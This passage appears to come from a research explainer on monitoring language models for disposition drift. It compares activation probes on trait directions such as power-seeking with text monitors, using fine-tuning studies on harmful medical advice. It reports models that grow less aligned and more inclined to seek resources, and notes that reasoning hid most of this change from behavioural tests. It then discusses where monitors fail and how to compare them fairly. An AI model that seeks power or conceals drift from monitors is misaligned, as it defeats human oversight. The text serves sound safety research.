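A model can also drift because of further training, and then its activations can reveal something that the prompt doesn't, since two versions of a model compute different activations from the same prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this kind of drift to compare internal readings with behavior.

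Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The dose was the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice, from 0% to 100%. To measure behavior, Kaplan asked each version 180 questions about whether it would take more resources, access or independence than its task required, and another language model classified the answers. Two sets of answers from the same version differed by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so the test was stable.

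The internal readings were projections onto seven trait directions, such as power-seeking and honesty, taken just before the model began answering each of 115 neutral prompts. The table gives the power-seeking reading as a percentage of its full shift between the 0% and 100% doses. The other columns show how many percentage points the share of aligned answers fell compared with the 0% version.

| Harmful share (Qwen) | Power-seeking reading | Fall, reasoning off | Fall, reasoning on |
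|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 | 12.1 |

At a dose of 75%, switching off reasoning exposed the change without any need to read activations. The internal reading had made most of its shift, and with reasoning off, behavior had made 71% of its full shift. With reasoning on, the same version's answers had barely changed, which makes the internal shift seem to come long before the behavioral one. In a separate test at the same dose, even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the behavioral change.

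The reading therefore matched the answer the model was inclined to give immediately, not the one it gave after reasoning. For an agent that reasons before each action, an alarm based on such a reading could be false whenever the reasoning changes the outcome.

Small gaps between the columns aren't good evidence of a lead either. At 50%, the reading had made 49% of its shift and the behavior without reasoning 35%, but two training runs that differed only in random seed could differ by 16% of the full shift on this reading. In Llama, the gap at 75% was larger, 94% against 61%, but both measures had clearly moved by then and Kaplan tested no dose between 0% and 75%. The doses are also separate versions of the model, so a difference between doses isn't a difference in time.

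Harmless training also shifted the readings. Training on correct advice alone shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading about twice as much as the subsequent addition of harmful content did, yet the model didn't become more self-interested. If a company trained a model first on correct advice and then on harmful advice, a chart could show most of the reading's total shift occurring before the behavior changed, even though the early shift had nothing to do with the harm. To rule this out, researchers need to compare each harmful version with one that had an equal amount of harmless training, as Kaplan did.

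The trait readings come from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), by Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, who did follow changes over time. They saved copies of four models every ten training steps and trained a monitor to estimate the share of misaligned answers from all seven projections. Across 24 runs on harmful data, the monitor raised its alarm before that share passed 6% in four, at the same saved copy in 16, and later in four, so the median lead was zero. This doesn't rule out an earlier internal sign, because the monitor was trained to estimate the current rate of misalignment, not to predict the future one.

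Nghiem and colleagues' monitor was more specific when it used several traits together. In one test, harmless training moved two of the models about two thirds as far as harmful training did, but the monitor flagged under 1% of safe copies across all four models. It had learned from labeled examples of both harmful and harmless training.

An agent's weights normally stay the same throughout a run, so differences between model versions can't help a monitor detect drift during that run. Any new internal state comes from new text, so the information argument applies again.

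### A fair comparison

To show that an internal signal came first, researchers would have to apply an activation monitor and a text monitor to the same runs under the same conditions. Gao's audit did much of this. It found that activations improved detection in two settings with a single input or reply but not in two agent settings. It didn't measure how much earlier one monitor fired than the other.

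The probe and the text monitor must both use information only up to the same moment. If the probe reads activations after the agent has finished reasoning, the text monitor should be given that reasoning. It should also be given the same history as the model, including the system prompt, tool results and earlier turns. If the text monitor lacked the system prompt and the probe's advantage disappears once it is added, the probe was detecting the prompt.

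The text monitor has to be strong, and it should predict what will happen next, which the judge in the data-leak study was not asked to do. It should also be trained on the same labeled runs as the probe, since otherwise the probe might outperform it because of its training examples. The comparison should also include simple predictors such as task type, step number and the number of failed attempts.

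Another useful control is to have a different model read the agent's transcript and to apply a probe to that model. If this probe predicts drift as early as the probe on the agent does, the early prediction doesn't depend on anything particular to the agent's own state.

The probe and the transcript monitor must have the same false-alarm rate, which the team should set on separate healthy runs. Suppose each monitor flags 5% of healthy runs and, before the onset of drift, 50 of 100 drifting runs. If they flag the same 50, adding the probe catches no new drifting runs, though it may still give earlier alarms. If only 30 of the runs they flag are the same, the pair catches 70, but it may also flag up to 10% of healthy runs. The team would then have to raise the thresholds until the pair flags 5% of healthy runs, recount the drifting runs caught before onset, and compare the times of the first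 alarms in each run.

If the probe still predicts drift earlier than the text monitor, that result applies only to the monitor tested. It doesn't show that the agent had a hidden intention or that the transcript lacked the evidence. A better language model might find the same evidence in the transcript, so researchers should name the monitor they used for comparison.
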